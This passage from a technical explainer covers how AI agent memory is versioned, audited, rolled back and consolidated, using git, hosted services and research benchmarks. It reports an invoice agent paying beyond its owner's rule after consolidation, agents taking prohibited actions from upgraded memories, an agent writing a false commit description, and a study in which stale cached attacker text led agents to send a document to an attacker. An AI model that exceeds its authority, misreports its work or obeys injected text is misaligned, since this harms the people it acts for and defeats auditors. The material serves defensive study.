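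It then deletes all later versions, which is a bad choice for an audit. If the owner restores Wednesday's version, the version the agent used on Friday disappears. The published procedure does not delete the events, so an auditor may still be able to rebuild Friday's version, but a safer design would keep the later versions and log the rollback as a new event.

Su and colleagues tested ChronoMem on two sets of long interactions, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench. The agent first took in the whole interaction and then received a request to go back to an earlier point. After that, it had to answer questions or write a summary as if the later part had never happened. They compared ChronoMem with three methods that leave the memory as it is:

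- telling the model to behave as if the rollback had happened
- giving it the same instruction along with the full history
- retrieving only the passages most similar to the request

The table gives the range across three models, with the best of the three other methods in each case. The tests use different measures, so only the columns are comparable.

| Test | Best other method | ChronoMem | Gain in points |
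|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LoCoMo | 19.4–28.9 | 31.3–38.5 | 7.2–11.9 |
| Questions, MemoryAgentBench | 31.0–35.5 | 44.6–55.1 | 13.6–20.9 |
| Summaries, LoCoMo | 14–21 | 17–25 | 2–4 |
| Summaries, MemoryAgentBench | 1–8 | 7–14 | 5–6 |

Su and colleagues report an average gain of about ten percentage points. The twelve differences in their results average 9.1 points, with larger gains on questions (13.9) than on summaries (4.3). All three models had only seven or eight billion parameters. A stronger model might be better at ignoring later information when told to, which would narrow the gap.

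ChronoMem was much worse at finding the right version. Its first choice was right for 20.5% of the requests on LoCoMo and 33.4% on MemoryAgentBench (the latter figure is from the paper's table; its text gives 39.4%). The right version was among its top five candidates 38.9% and 60.2% of the time, respectively. The answers probably improved anyway because neighbouring versions share most of their content. That overlap would not help the owner of the invoice agent, since a rollback that stops one version too late leaves the $5,000 line in place. The program should show her what a rollback would change and let her confirm it, or she should pick the version by number.

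### What a rollback does not undo

Restoring Wednesday's memory would not recover Friday's $4,800. Su and colleagues exclude effects on outside systems from ChronoMem's scope. If the agent's only record of the payment was in its memory, it might find the invoice in its inbox after a rollback and pay it again. The builder should therefore keep a payment record that memory rollbacks don't change, and have the agent check it before paying. Replaying the log to rebuild an earlier state could also send old payments again, so Fowler routes all messages to outside systems through a gateway that the program switches off during replay.

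The model's server can also retain what a rollback removed. As the model processes text, the server stores intermediate results in a key/value cache so it doesn't have to process the same text again at the next step. If an application deletes part of a session but continues with the old cache, the model still uses the deleted text.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, measured the consequences with an agent that had to send a sensitive document to the finance desk, the approved recipient. Earlier in the session, the agent had explored a branch containing an attacker's address. The application had rejected that branch and deleted it from the transcript. The attacker's text came in a retrieved document, a tool result or a user's message, and its wording was neutral, suggestive or commanding. Testing each combination on seven open-weight models made 63 cases.

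In each case, Zhang and Yang gave the model the same new text twice, once with the old cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript. The agent sent the document to the attacker in 25 of the 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt one. The attack succeeded in 7 of 21 cases even when the wording named a recipient without giving a command. When Zhang and Yang replaced only the attacker's words in the cached text with neutral ones of the same length, all 25 failures disappeared, so the cause was what the deleted text said and not the extra length of the cache.

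Two models failed in all nine of their cases, and three never failed. In every case, the outcome with the old cache matched the outcome when the attacker's text was still in the prompt. The old cache therefore made the deletion ineffective, but it did not make the text more persuasive. The rollback function of LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, did not help because it cleaned the transcript but did not change the cache.

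This affects only applications that keep a session's cache after a rollback. Zhang and Yang exempt servers that reuse cached results only for text in the current request, and they list the hidden caches of commercial providers as unknown. They tested rejected branches within a session, not rollbacks of long-term memory. The simplest precaution when restoring an agent's memory is to end any session that has read the discarded version and start a new one with a fresh cache.

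### Services that keep revisions of single entries

Builders who don't want to write their own log can use a hosted memory service that saves old versions. Google's Memory Bank (formerly part of Vertex AI Agent Engine) and Anthropic's memory stores both save versions of individual memories, whereas ChronoMem saves versions of the whole memory. The table draws on Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* and Anthropic's guide to its memory stores.

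| | Google Memory Bank | Anthropic memory stores |
|---|---|---|
| How long versions last | 365 days by default; the developer can change this | 30 days, and longer for the recent versions of a memory still in use |
| After someone deletes the memory | Up to 48 hours | Subject to the same 30 days |
| Restoring an old version | A rollback command | The developer writes the old text back |
| Can the developer turn versions off? | Yes, for the whole service or a single request | The guide describes no such setting |

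Google's 48-hour limit could easily erase a deleted memory's history before anyone can audit it. Google's consolidation process can delete a memory automatically when new information contradicts it. If that happens at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the history is gone by 6 p.m. on Sunday, before an auditor starts work on Monday. The long default retention period doesn't help, because it applies only while the memory exists.

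On the other hand, when Google's service generates a memory from a conversation, the saved version includes both the final text and the facts extracted before consolidation merged them with the old text. An auditor can therefore tell whether a mistake was already in the extracted facts or came from the merging. The auditor can trace those facts to a particular conversation only if the developer attached a label identifying the data source when requesting the memory.

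Anthropic's versions record more about who made a change. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, each one identifies a user, an API key (a calling program's credential), a service account or an agent's session. A version that identifies a session does not record who started it, so the auditor has to look up the session separately. The session's event stream also includes the agent's reads of its memory files, which help establish which memories it had seen before acting.

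Restoring entries one at a time can produce a combination of entries that never existed. If the owner rolls back the line about $5,000 but leaves the later note "small invoices no longer need the owner's attention", the agent may go on paying without asking. To restore the whole memory as of Wednesday, a program has to find the last version of every entry before that time, including entries since deleted, and remove the entries created later. Anthropic has no command for this, and one of its stores can now hold 10,000 memories, up from 2,000. This also becomes impossible once any of the needed versions have expired, so a builder who may need to restore the whole memory should export the versions regularly or save full snapshots.

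## Keeping memory in a git repository

Git saves all the files in a folder together, so one command can restore an agent's whole memory as it was on, say, Wednesday, and nobody has to find the right version of each entry. Willison writes in *Using Git with coding agents* that coding agents are already fluent in git. An agent that keeps its memory in text files therefore needs little extra software to get a version history.

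A git project lives in a repository, a folder whose changes git can track. To save a version, a person or program makes a commit, and git does the following:

1. It computes a hash of each file's content and stores the content under that hash. Identical content has an identical hash, which is how git avoids storing unchanged files twice.
2. It stores a list of the file names and their hashes. This list, the tree, gets its own hash.
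3. It stores the commit itself, which contains the tree's hash, the hash of the previous commit (its parent), the names of the author and committer, the times and a message.

If Sₜ is the memory at version t and H is the hash function, the commit's identifier is

id(t) = H(tree(Sₜ), id(t−1), names, times, message)

Because id(t−1) is one of the inputs, changing Tuesday's commit changes the identifier of that commit and every later one. A branch is a name, such as "main", that points to the latest commit in a line of history. Git moves the pointer forward with each new commit.

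### The invoice example in git

Suppose the invoice agent keeps its notes on payments in a file called payments.md, one note per line, and commits after every change. On Friday evening, the auditor starts with `git log`, which lists the commits from newest to oldest. (The hashes are invented, and the outputs here are shortened.)

```
e5d9c07  Thu 23:10  Tidy payment notes
c48b1fa  Thu 15:42  Note approved payment of $3,400
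9b2e6d3  Wed 11:05  Note approved payment of $1,200
5f07a9e  Tue 14:31  Note supplier's remark on small invoices
1c83e24  Mon 09:02  Note owner's rule on invoices
```

`git diff` compares two versions, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one. The auditor compares the last two:

```
-Ask the owner before paying any invoice.
-Supplier's email: invoices under $5,000 are usually paid without approval.
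-Owner approved a payment of $1,200.
-Owner approved a payment of $3,400.
+Invoices under $5,000 may be paid without asking.
```

He now knows that the memory contained the owner's rule until late on Thursday.

`git blame` gives the last commit that changed each line of a file:

```
e5d9c07 (Invoice agent, Thu 23:10) Invoices under $5,000 may be paid without asking.
```

The auditor can also search the history for text. `git log -S "5,000"` lists the commits that changed how often "5,000" occurs. Here it lists only Tuesday's commit, because the consolidation removed one mention of the figure and added another, leaving the count unchanged. The search leads him to the note about the supplier's email.

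The owner can undo the consolidation by running `git revert e5d9c07`, which adds a new commit that restores the four old lines and removes the new one. The consolidation stays in the history, whereas a rollback in ChronoMem deletes the later versions. If a later commit has changed the same lines, git reports a conflict and somebody has to decide what the file should contain.

`git bisect` helps when the agent's behavior has changed but nobody can find a line that explains it. The auditor names an early commit where the behavior was good and a later one where it was bad. Git checks out the commit halfway between them, the auditor tests it, and Git repeats the process on the half that contains the change. A thousand commits take about ten tests, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Each test would load one version of the memory into a copy of the agent and check how it handles a $4,800 invoice.

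This method assumes that the behavior changed only once. It also needs reliable verdicts, because one mistake sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. A single run can give the wrong verdict, since an agent may ask on one run and pay on the next. If each verdict has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Running each test five times and taking the majority raises this to about 99%, if the errors are independent.

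### How Letta's MemFS uses git

MemFS gives each agent its own repository. For cloud agents, Letta hosts the main copy, and the harness places a working copy on whatever computer the agent is using. The agent edits the files with ordinary file tools. An edit stays on that computer until the agent commits it and pushes it to the main copy. It is then part of the agent's memory everywhere.

Each Markdown file begins with the memory's name and a short description. Every prompt includes the files at the top level of the repository or, for older agents, the files in a folder called system/. According to Letta's *Changelog*, new cloud agents have used the top-level layout since version 0.32.18. Each folder left out of the prompt has its own index, a file called MEMORY.md, and the top-level index lists these folders so that the agent can find them.

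In MemFS, an agent can change its prompt by moving a file, without editing any text. If it moves the file containing the owner's payment rule from the top level into a subfolder, the rule drops out of the prompt, and git shows only a renamed file. Auditors should therefore treat file moves as changes to the memory.

Background agents do much of the upkeep. They review recent conversations, consolidate the useful lessons and update the files, a process that Letta's *Memory & dreaming* calls dreaming. The user can schedule dreaming after a set number of steps or whenever the harness compacts the context. Each background agent works in a git worktree, an extra working folder attached to the same repository, so that it doesn't disturb the main agent. Letta's announcement of the design describes reflection that merges its results back automatically, and a "defragmentation" job that backs up the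 memory, then splits large files and merges duplicates until 15 to 25 focused files remain.

The user can browse the commits and diffs in Letta's web app, but usually only after the changes have taken effect. With the option "Agent reviews before applying", the agent checks and revises the proposed updates in a second background conversation, without asking the user for approval. Recent versions of Letta also include a silent background worker for memory upkeep and a step that repairs git conflicts after a turn, so software may determine which of two conflicting memories survives.

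### Whether git improves an agent's performance

*Git Context Controller* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early system, which first appeared in 2025, that used git to help an agent through a single long task. The agent can commit its progress, branch to try an alternative, merge the results and look up earlier work. Each commit adds a summary, which a model writes from the previous summary and the latest work. A separate file records every observation, thought and action as it happens.

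The team added the parts one at a time to an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks. The agent solved 67.2% without the system and 69.1% with a project plan and commits. Adding the detailed logs and a lookup command for reading them raised this to 75.3%, the largest gain, and the full system reached 80.2%. These results support detailed records more than version control. The team did not test the same files without git, and the lookup command showed the agent only the latest commit record.

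DiffMem, another project from 2025, keeps an assistant's long-term memory in a repository. Its developer writes in *I replaced vector databases with Git for AI memory (PoC)* that a user can return to any past point and see "exactly what the AI knew then". The user can see what the memory contained at that point, but not which parts the program's search put into the model's context.

In *GitOfThoughts*, Shekar, H S and Krishnan (2026) ran the most direct test of git as a memory store. Their system saves each scored step of an agent's reasoning as a commit. To see whether the choice of store affects accuracy, they compared five conditions: no memory, a Markdown file, a vector database (which searches by similarity of meaning), a graph of linked concepts, and git. In the first round, a model solved some study problems and wrote one general lesson from each, leaving out the answer. Every store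 received the same lessons, and the model then tried new problems.

The problems came from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MATH-500 (mathematics). The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no memory. Only the first round included the graph store. In the 500-problem test, the memory held 2,000 solved problems.

| Test | New problems | Markdown | Vector | Graph | Git |
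|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, one attempt | 40 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| MATH-500, one attempt | 40 | −2.5 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| GPQA, full agent | 40 | −7.5 | +5.0 | | +15.0 |
| GPQA, full agent, repeated | 98 | +5.1 | −9.2 | | +1.0 |
| MATH-500, one attempt | 500 | +0.2 | +1.6 | | −0.8 |

All of these changes could be zero. Git initially showed a gain of 15 points, but the team repeated the test with more problems before reporting it, and the gain shrank to one point. With 500 problems, the only clear gain (3.4 points) came from generating five answers and taking the most common one, which uses no memory.

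Memory helped when it contained nearly the same problem. Shekar and colleagues gave the model one worked example with each of 200 hard problems and varied how similar the example was to the problem. An identical or paraphrased problem raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model by 12.0 and 13.5 points, respectively, and that of a 32-billion-parameter model by 28.5 and 22.5 points. An example with the same method but different numbers changed the two models' accuracy by −4.1 and −3.6 points, and neither change is distinguishable from zero. The models were apparently finding the answer in the example rather than learning the method from it.

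These results are weak evidence about the value of an invoice agent's memory, because even a skilled agent needs memory to know what its owner told it on Monday. The team also didn't test the strongest models, or memories that keep full reasoning records. The comparison between stores is more relevant here, though it can't rule out small differences. With 500 problems, git's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 4.2 points worse than no memory to 2.4 points better.

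Builders have no good evidence that git will make an agent more or less accurate. The reasons to use it are inspection and recovery. Shekar and colleagues, for example, used a single git command to search every commit for the expected test answers, to make sure that none had leaked into the memory. A write took about 15 milliseconds and a read about 48. Both are slower than with a plain file, but short compared with a typical model call.

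They also considered a simpler alternative, an append-only text file with hashes and a search tool, which they concede would provide much of what git does. Git's main structural advantage is merging. When they put five pairs of contradictory lessons on separate branches, git reported all five as conflicts, whereas joining the files kept every contradiction without a warning. But this worked only when each topic had its own file, so that both versions of a lesson were in the same place. If "Ask before paying any invoice" is in payments.md and the opposite rule is in suppliers.md, git will merge them without reporting a conflict.

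### Where git falls short of an append-only log

*Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) describes commit messages as an append-only log of decisions, which is true of a single commit but not of a branch. Nobody can alter a commit without changing its identifier, but a branch is only a pointer, and several ordinary commands can move it. `git commit --amend` replaces the latest commit, `git rebase` can rewrite a series of commits, and `git reset` can move the branch back so that later commits are no longer on it. `git push --force` imposes the result on another copy of the repository.

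If somebody rewrites Tuesday's commit to remove the supplier from the note, the log can still show the same five messages and times, because the program that makes a commit can set its times. The hashes from Tuesday onward will differ, but the auditor can notice this only if he has an older hash or copy to compare. Git keeps the original commits for a while. On an ordinary working copy, a local record of where each branch used to point normally protects them for 30 days. A shared server repository often has no such record, and its routine cleanup may delete them after about two weeks.

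Git doesn't record text that is added and deleted between commits. Suppose the agent writes "Owner travelling, don't ask today" at 9:00 on Friday, reads it before making a payment at 9:05, deletes it at 9:10 and commits at 9:30. No saved version of the memory contains the line, so an auditor can't use the repository to explain the payment. Only a transcript that includes the agent's file edits would show the line. If the agent saves a dozen changes in one commit, the auditor sees their combined effect but not their order.

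Author names are unreliable too. Git takes them from the settings on the local computer, and as Clawdemy's *AI-authored commits and PRs* points out, it verifies neither the author nor the committer. kody-w (2026), in *The Attribution Problem*, describes finding his own name and picture on GitHub next to 338 lines of code that he never wrote, because the coding agent Claude Code had used his settings. If the invoice agent runs on the owner's laptop, blame may produce this:

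```
e5d9c07 (Owner, Thu 23:10) Invoices under $5,000 may be paid without asking.
```

An auditor who didn't know about the settings could easily take this as proof that she gave permission.

The agent usually writes the commit messages as well. "Tidy payment notes" is true but omits the removal of an instruction from the owner. Stetsenko observes that an agent's message typically just summarizes the diff. He proposes adding structured lines for constraints, rejected alternatives and the author's confidence, but has not yet tested whether they help. These lines would not stop an agent from writing a false description, as an agent did in the Hugging Face case.

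### Why a saved version is not a derivation link

Even if the history is complete, nobody has rewritten it, and the names and messages are accurate, the auditor may not be able to tell whether the owner gave permission.

If he runs blame on the version just before the consolidation, every line has its own origin:

```
1c83e24 (Mon) Ask the owner before paying any invoice.
5f07a9e (Tue) Supplier's email: invoices under $5,000 are usually paid without approval.
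9b2e6d3 (Wed) Owner approved a payment of $1,200.
c48b1fa (Thu) Owner approved a payment of $3,400.
```

On the version after the consolidation, git blame returns only the consolidation commit, e5d9c07. Whenever a model rewrites a file, blame assigns every changed line to the commit that records the rewrite. The parent commit still contains the old text, but git has no field that links a new line to the old lines it came from. Blame has options for tracing moved or copied lines, but they depend on matching text and fail once a model has paraphrased it.

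In this example, the $5,000 figure is a strong hint. Suppose instead that a consolidation turns forty notes from six files into twelve notes. The diff shows forty lines removed and twelve added. Any of the twelve could be based on one old note, on several, on something the model read in a transcript, or on no source at all.

The owner may instead have given permission on Thursday. If the agent had saved her remark in payments.md, the diff would show it among the removed lines, which would answer the auditor's question. But the agent may have recorded only the payment, and the nightly job could have taken the permission from the day's transcripts, which many consolidation jobs also read. The file would then go through exactly the same versions whether or not she gave permission, and the auditor could not use git to determine which happened.

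Git's history shows what the memory contained before a change, but it doesn't automatically link the new text to the material it was derived from, some of which may never have been in the repository. Some memory systems store these derivation links with each entry. With git, the program that makes the commit has to add them.

Tools for source code already do part of this. Every commit by GitHub's cloud-based coding agent now includes the address of the session's logs, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). Each commit also lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, which avoids kody-w's problem. Git AI is more detailed and links each AI-written line to the part of the conversation that produced it, as Cunniffe explains in *Shipping Message-level Attribution*.

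Without a link, the auditor has to search the transcripts for a likely source, which works poorly. Guo (2026), in *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle*, tested such searches for Rekal, a tool he develops that records which agent sessions led to which commits. He used those records as the answer key for his test questions. Each search scored one divided by the rank of the right session, so first place scores 1 and fourth place 0.25. On his two largest collections, the best settings averaged about 0.31 and 0.24, roughly equivalent to always ranking the right session third or fourth. A plain word search scored below 0.03.

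A link to a session is still less precise than a link to a passage. If a consolidation job reads a hundred transcripts and lists them all in its commit, an auditor may have to search every one to find the source of a single line.

### Settings and habits that narrow the gaps

The harness, not the agent, should commit each change separately, before the agent's next action. The history then includes even a line that exists for only ten minutes. At 15 milliseconds each, 10,000 commits would add about two and a half minutes over the agent's lifetime.

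When several agents share a folder, each agent should commit only the files it changed. Letta's instructions for its agents, copied in skills.sh's *syncing-memory-filesystem* (2026), are to select those files by path and commit them in the same shell call. Otherwise, one agent could commit another's half-finished edit under its own commit message.

The harness can also write the structured part of the message. For Thursday night's consolidation, it might look like this:

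```
Consolidate payment notes

Step: nightly consolidation
Model: [version and settings]
Inputs: c48b1fa:payments.md, transcripts Mon-Thu
Removes-instruction-from: owner
Approved-by: nobody
```

The harness can fill in most of these fields from what it did. It can fill in "Removes-instruction-from" only if the memory stores, with each line, whether that line came from the owner.

The harness should push every commit to a server that the agent cannot administer, to protect the history from rewriting. Git's `receive.denyNonFastForwards` setting makes the server refuse forced pushes that rewrite a branch, and `receive.denyDeletes` makes it refuse pushes that delete one. The server's administrator can bypass these settings, so the auditor also needs signatures or copies held elsewhere.

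Consolidation should happen on its own branch and in its own commit, and somebody should review the diff before the merge. Guo argues that this gives an agent's memory a check besides the model's own judgment. The check is weaker for memory than for code, because a programmer can test code before merging it, while a reviewer of notes mostly has to read them. Letta's option of having the agent do the review may catch some mistakes, but a model that saw nothing wrong with dropping the owner's rule might also approve the result.

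The reviewer should start with the removed lines and find where each missing instruction or limit went. He should then ask who gave each new permission. If the owner had seen the five-line diff on Thursday night, she would probably have noticed that it removed her own rule, and Friday's payment would not have gone out.

Large reorganizations are harder to review because reviewers can miss a changed rule among dozens of moved paragraphs. It helps to move files in one commit and reword them in another, since git can detect an unchanged file under a new name. The final merge should not combine ("squash") these commits.

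A company with 100,000 customers won't have people read a diff for each one every night. It could instead keep permissions and spending limits in a separate file, require a person to approve changes to that file, and merge changes to other notes automatically. The harness would also have to check payments against the reviewed file alone. Otherwise a consolidation could write "invoices under $5,000 may be paid without asking" into a file that no one reviews, and the agent might follow it.

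## How reflection and consolidation remove the source of a memory

In the invoice example, the nightly job read four notes and wrote one line. Three recorded what the owner had said or approved, and the fourth quoted the supplier. The new line mentions neither the owner nor the supplier. A typical consolidation job selects entries, groups them, derives a general statement from them, writes it to memory, and discards or overwrites the original entries. A single model call may cover several of these steps, but each step can lose different information.

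### What each step can lose

A reflection or consolidation job can leave out cases that contradict its conclusion because it reads only some of the notes. Suppose the owner refused a $2,900 payment in the spring, and the agent filed its note about this under the supplier's name. A job that reads only the current week's payment notes will miss the refusal.

Programs usually group entries by similarity of meaning. All four notes are about approving invoices, so the supplier's remark goes in the same group as the owner's rule, even though the two don't carry the same authority.

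Abstraction loses the most. It drops the supplier's name, the days of the week and the number of approvals. It also turns the habit described in the email ("usually paid without approval") into a permission ("may be paid without asking"). The agent got the owner's two approvals by following Monday's rule, but they now serve as support for dropping it. Ding and colleagues add that a summary can lose the one date or identifier that a later action needs and still score well on general tests of recall.

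The program can save only the parts of a result that its record format has fields for. If there is no field for sources, it can't record which notes it used, even when that list is available while it runs. A reader also can't tell a rule based on two approvals from one based on two hundred unless the record includes a count.

Discarding the inputs makes all these losses permanent. Reflection originally kept them. Generative Agents, the 2023 simulation, stored its characters' observations and pointers from each reflection to the observations behind it. Mem0, a popular memory library, at first let a model update a stored fact by replacing its text. Its code now also contains "additive" instructions for collecting new facts. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted both sets of instructions, along with those of several other systems, for an experiment in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. Their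 additive version tells the model to keep anything meaningful and leave duplicates to be removed in a later step. The version based on Graphiti, Zep's engine, warns the model that the original conversation will not be available when the agent retrieves the memory.

### Authority collapse

Zhan and colleagues call it "authority collapse" when consolidation keeps a claim but erases the source information that limited what the agent could do with it. The invoice line is an example because it reads the same whether or not the owner gave permission.

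Let Π(ℓ) be the set of actions that a claim with authority label ℓ may justify, and Π̂(m) the set that the stored memory m appears to justify. The memory has gained authority that its source never had if

Π̂(m) ⊈ Π(ℓ)

that is, if it appears to justify at least one action that the source could not. The supplier's email would justify mentioning the remark to the owner. The consolidated line appears to justify paying without her. This can happen even if the claim is true.

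To measure how often models do this, the team built AuthMem-Bench. They took 50 customer-service conversations from existing datasets, covering airlines, shops and a telecom company, and added a short exchange to each in two versions. In one example, a customer asks about an airline's cancellation policy. In the first version, she mentions that her home city is Asterhaven (an invented place). In the second, the airline's lookup tool returns the policy along with a third-party report of the same claim, which she never mentions or confirms. Everything else is the same. The team did this for seven kinds of claim per conversation, making 350 pairs.

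Each of seven models then turned every conversation into memories using seven sets of instructions, five from existing memory systems and two written by the team. Another model judged whether each claim was missing, kept with its source, or kept as if it had the user's authority.

The models left out 74.0% of the unauthorized claims, kept 8.2% with their source and upgraded 17.8%, which is about 68% of the claims they stored. Upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions. The fault is therefore widespread, but this figure does not measure how frequent it is, because one upgrade in 350 claims was enough for a combination to count. The exception, GPT-5.5 with Mem0's older instructions, stored none of the 350 unauthorized claims, so it had none to upgrade.

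A model can have a low upgrade rate because it keeps few claims. GPT-5.5 upgraded only 5.2% of unauthorized claims on average, compared with 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it kept only 11.2% of them and upgraded nearly half of the ones it kept.

How often the models upgraded a claim also depended on the kind of claim. They turned 34.2% of outside procedures, the kind closest to the invoice line, into standing rules, which was 85.5% of the procedures they kept. They rarely turned outside suggestions into user preferences, doing so for 3.3% of all such claims and 20.7% of those they kept.

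### How much the instructions matter

The published counts also show how the instructions affected the claims that survived. The last column below is calculated from those counts across all seven models.

| Instructions | What they tell the model about sources | Upgraded, as a share of unauthorized claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0-inspired (written for the study) | Add no information about provenance | 95.7% |
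| Mem0, older version | Use only user and assistant messages | 94.9% |
| Minimal (written for the study) | Nothing | 85.3% |
| Letta | Nothing | 72.7% |
| Graphiti | Nothing | 72.1% |
| Mem0, additive version | Attribute statements correctly to the user or the assistant | 50.1% |
| LangMem | Mark uncertain or reported information as such | 47.3% |

The two sets that ask for some form of attribution did best, but even with these, the models upgraded about half of the claims they kept. The sets also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't prove that asking for attribution caused the better results.

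Zhan and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled test, in which they kept the minimal instructions but marked one passage in each conversation that the models had to store. The models could then no longer avoid upgrading a claim by leaving it out, and upgrades rose from 21.6% to 55.8% of all unauthorized claims. When the models were also told to preserve who had made each claim, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it, upgrades fell to 9.9%, and the models kept almost as many claims as before.

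The models behind that average varied widely. When asked to preserve sources, Gemini 3.1 Pro upgraded 2 of the 350 claims and GPT-5.4 mini upgraded 104. The team concludes that the main weakness lies in the underlying model, but its own analysis only partly supports this. Across the 49 combinations, the choice of model accounts for 63% of the differences in how many claims were upgraded, and the choice of instructions for 21%. For the share of claims kept with their source, the instructions account for 66% of the differences and the model for 20%. A builder who can't change the model should still rewrite the instructions, which takes very little effort.

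These results don't rank the products. All seven sets of instructions had to return the same output, a list of memories with a text and a type, with no field for the source. A product that saves a session number next to each memory could lose the source from the text and still have it in the record. The experiment also covers only one consolidation of each conversation. An agent that consolidates every night gives the model a new chance each time to drop "according to the supplier", and a later pass that reads only the memory can't put it back. (Repeated rewriting can also make an agent worse at its tasks, a separate problem.)

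The judgments seem reliable enough. Two other models rechecked a sample weighted towards doubtful cases, and using the majority judgment would have changed only 0.57% of all outcomes.

### From an upgraded memory to an unauthorized action

An upgraded memory does no harm until the agent acts on it. To measure that step separately, Zhan and colleagues gave each model a memory they had written themselves, then a request that left out a necessary detail contained in the memory. The agent should use the detail if it came from the user, but otherwise should not act on it without checking.

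| What the agent received | Took the prohibited action | Took the authorized action |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim alone, with a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim alone, with the lowest label of any source in the conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The claim alone, with the correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
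| The claim with its source in words and the correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The two figures in the first row had to be nearly equal, because the agent saw the same text in both cases. The 50.3% measures how often an agent acts on an upgraded memory that is already in its context and relevant to the task, not how often agents exceed their authority in everyday use.

Naming the source in the text did not reliably solve the problem. Agents that read "A third-party report says that the user's home city is Asterhaven" still often used the city as if the user had given it. A general warning made them more cautious about everything, including what the user had actually said.

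The fourth row shows the results of a cautious rule from computer security that gives anything derived from several sources the trust level of the least trusted one. The rule made memory almost useless here, because nearly every conversation contains some tool output. Shah and Kathrotia foresee this problem and suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

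Correct labels were the only measure that stopped most of the prohibited actions without stopping the authorized ones. Part of this effect may come from the statement of what each label permits, which agents received with the labels but not when the source was given in words. One model, GPT-5.4 mini, still took the prohibited action in 33.1% of cases with a correct label, and in 13.4% when the text also named the source. This is another reason for the harness itself to check the label before a payment goes out.

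### Assigning the labels automatically

In practice, somebody or something has to work out the correct label. Zhan and colleagues tested a complete system in which Gemini 3.1 Pro consolidated the conversations and later carried out the tasks. In between, Qwen3.7-Max read each new memory together with the original conversation and picked the message that best supported it. A fixed rule then turned the type of message into one of three labels:

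- "Authorized" for a user's message
- "Attested" for the assistant's own statements, which can't establish what the user wants
- "Unendorsed" for tool results, which the agent may mention but not act on without the user's approval

The agent took the prohibited action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) without labels and in none with them. It completed 139 of the 350 authorized tasks without labels and 140 with them. Labels could not increase completions much, because in 94 of the authorized cases the claim never got into memory.

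Zero is an encouraging result, but all 350 cases come from the same 50 conversations. If we count each conversation only once, which is the team's own cautious method for such results, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

This method works only while the conversation still exists. An agent that has been consolidating in place for a year can't label its existing memories, because Qwen3.7-Max would have nothing to compare them with. The harness should assign the label when it writes the memory and save it along with the number of the supporting message, so that an auditor can check the label.

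The three labels are also a policy choice, as the team acknowledges. This policy would go wrong for the invoice agent. The company's accounting system might contain payment limits that the owner has signed, but its output would be labelled "Unendorsed" because the system is a tool. If the owner pasted the supplier's email into the chat to ask what it meant, the supplier's figure could be labelled "Authorized" because the email would be part of a user's message. A junior clerk using the same chat would have as much authority as the owner. A builder would have to replace "user", "assistant" and "tool" with the people and systems that have authority over payments.

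The benchmark's conversations are also clearer than real ones, because the user either states the claim in full or never adopts it. An owner who answers "sounds fine" to a long message that mentions the $5,000 figure somewhere in the middle fits neither case, and much of an auditor's work would probably involve cases like hers. The method also has to pick one supporting message for a line that combines the owner's approvals with the supplier's figure, even though no single message supports all of it.

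### When the program drops the source

Sources can disappear through ordinary software bugs as well as through a model's wording. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) describe two such bugs that they found while turning a research system into a product at IBM.

In one system, a model writes one to three short lessons after each task, and a consolidation step merges lessons that amount to the same advice into guidelines. Each guideline has a support count, the number of lessons it came from. For one model, 290 lessons became 191 guidelines, 144 of which came from a single lesson. The agent can receive either all the guidelines or a selection, and one selection mode always includes those with a support count of three or more.

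The first bug was in the code that built the record for a merged guideline. It copied a fixed list of fields and dropped the rest without an error message. The dropped fields included the support count and a tag that another team relied on, which recorded the method that had generated the lesson. The text of the guidelines was unaffected, so nobody could have noticed the loss by reading them.

The second bug inflated the count. The model listed the numbers of the lessons it had merged, and if it repeated a number, the program counted that lesson twice. A merge listed as lessons 4, 9 and 9 would have had a support of three instead of two. An automated code reviewer found this bug before any person did.

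The team's solution was a rule that the program now enforces and tests. If N lessons go into consolidation and G is the set of guidelines that comes out, then

Σ support(g) = N, summed over every g in G

The counts of the 191 guidelines must add up to 290, the number of lessons. If the model doesn't assign a lesson to any guideline, the program keeps that lesson unchanged.

Checking the total catches lost and duplicated lessons, but not a lesson that the model assigned to the wrong guideline. For an audit, the program should save the lessons' identifiers and check that each one appears exactly once. It should also copy every field it doesn't recognize, since a fixed list of fields fails again whenever somebody adds a new one.

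Jayaram and colleagues conclude that every earlier step has to preserve any field that a later step uses. Provenance needs more protection than that, because often no later step uses it. Losing a support count breaks the selection of guidelines, so somebody may investigate, whereas losing the speaker's name causes no problem until an auditor asks for it.

A correct count can also mislead. One guideline was wrong even though many separate lessons supported it. Under this guideline, the agent had to keep requesting pages of results until a page had fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed the limit was 20 when the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had passed without any memory. In the invoice example, a support of two would correctly show that the owner approved two payments, but no number of individual approvals gives the agent permission to stop asking.

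Consolidation can also remove rare lessons. The team first asked for a small set of highly relevant rules and got twelve, which "read well" but raised the agent's success rate by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for the full set of 191. The team attributes the difference to the lessons that had come up only once, which a summarizer tends to treat as unimportant. An owner's instruction also usually comes up only once, so consolidation could remove it for the same reason.

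### Constraints lost in compaction

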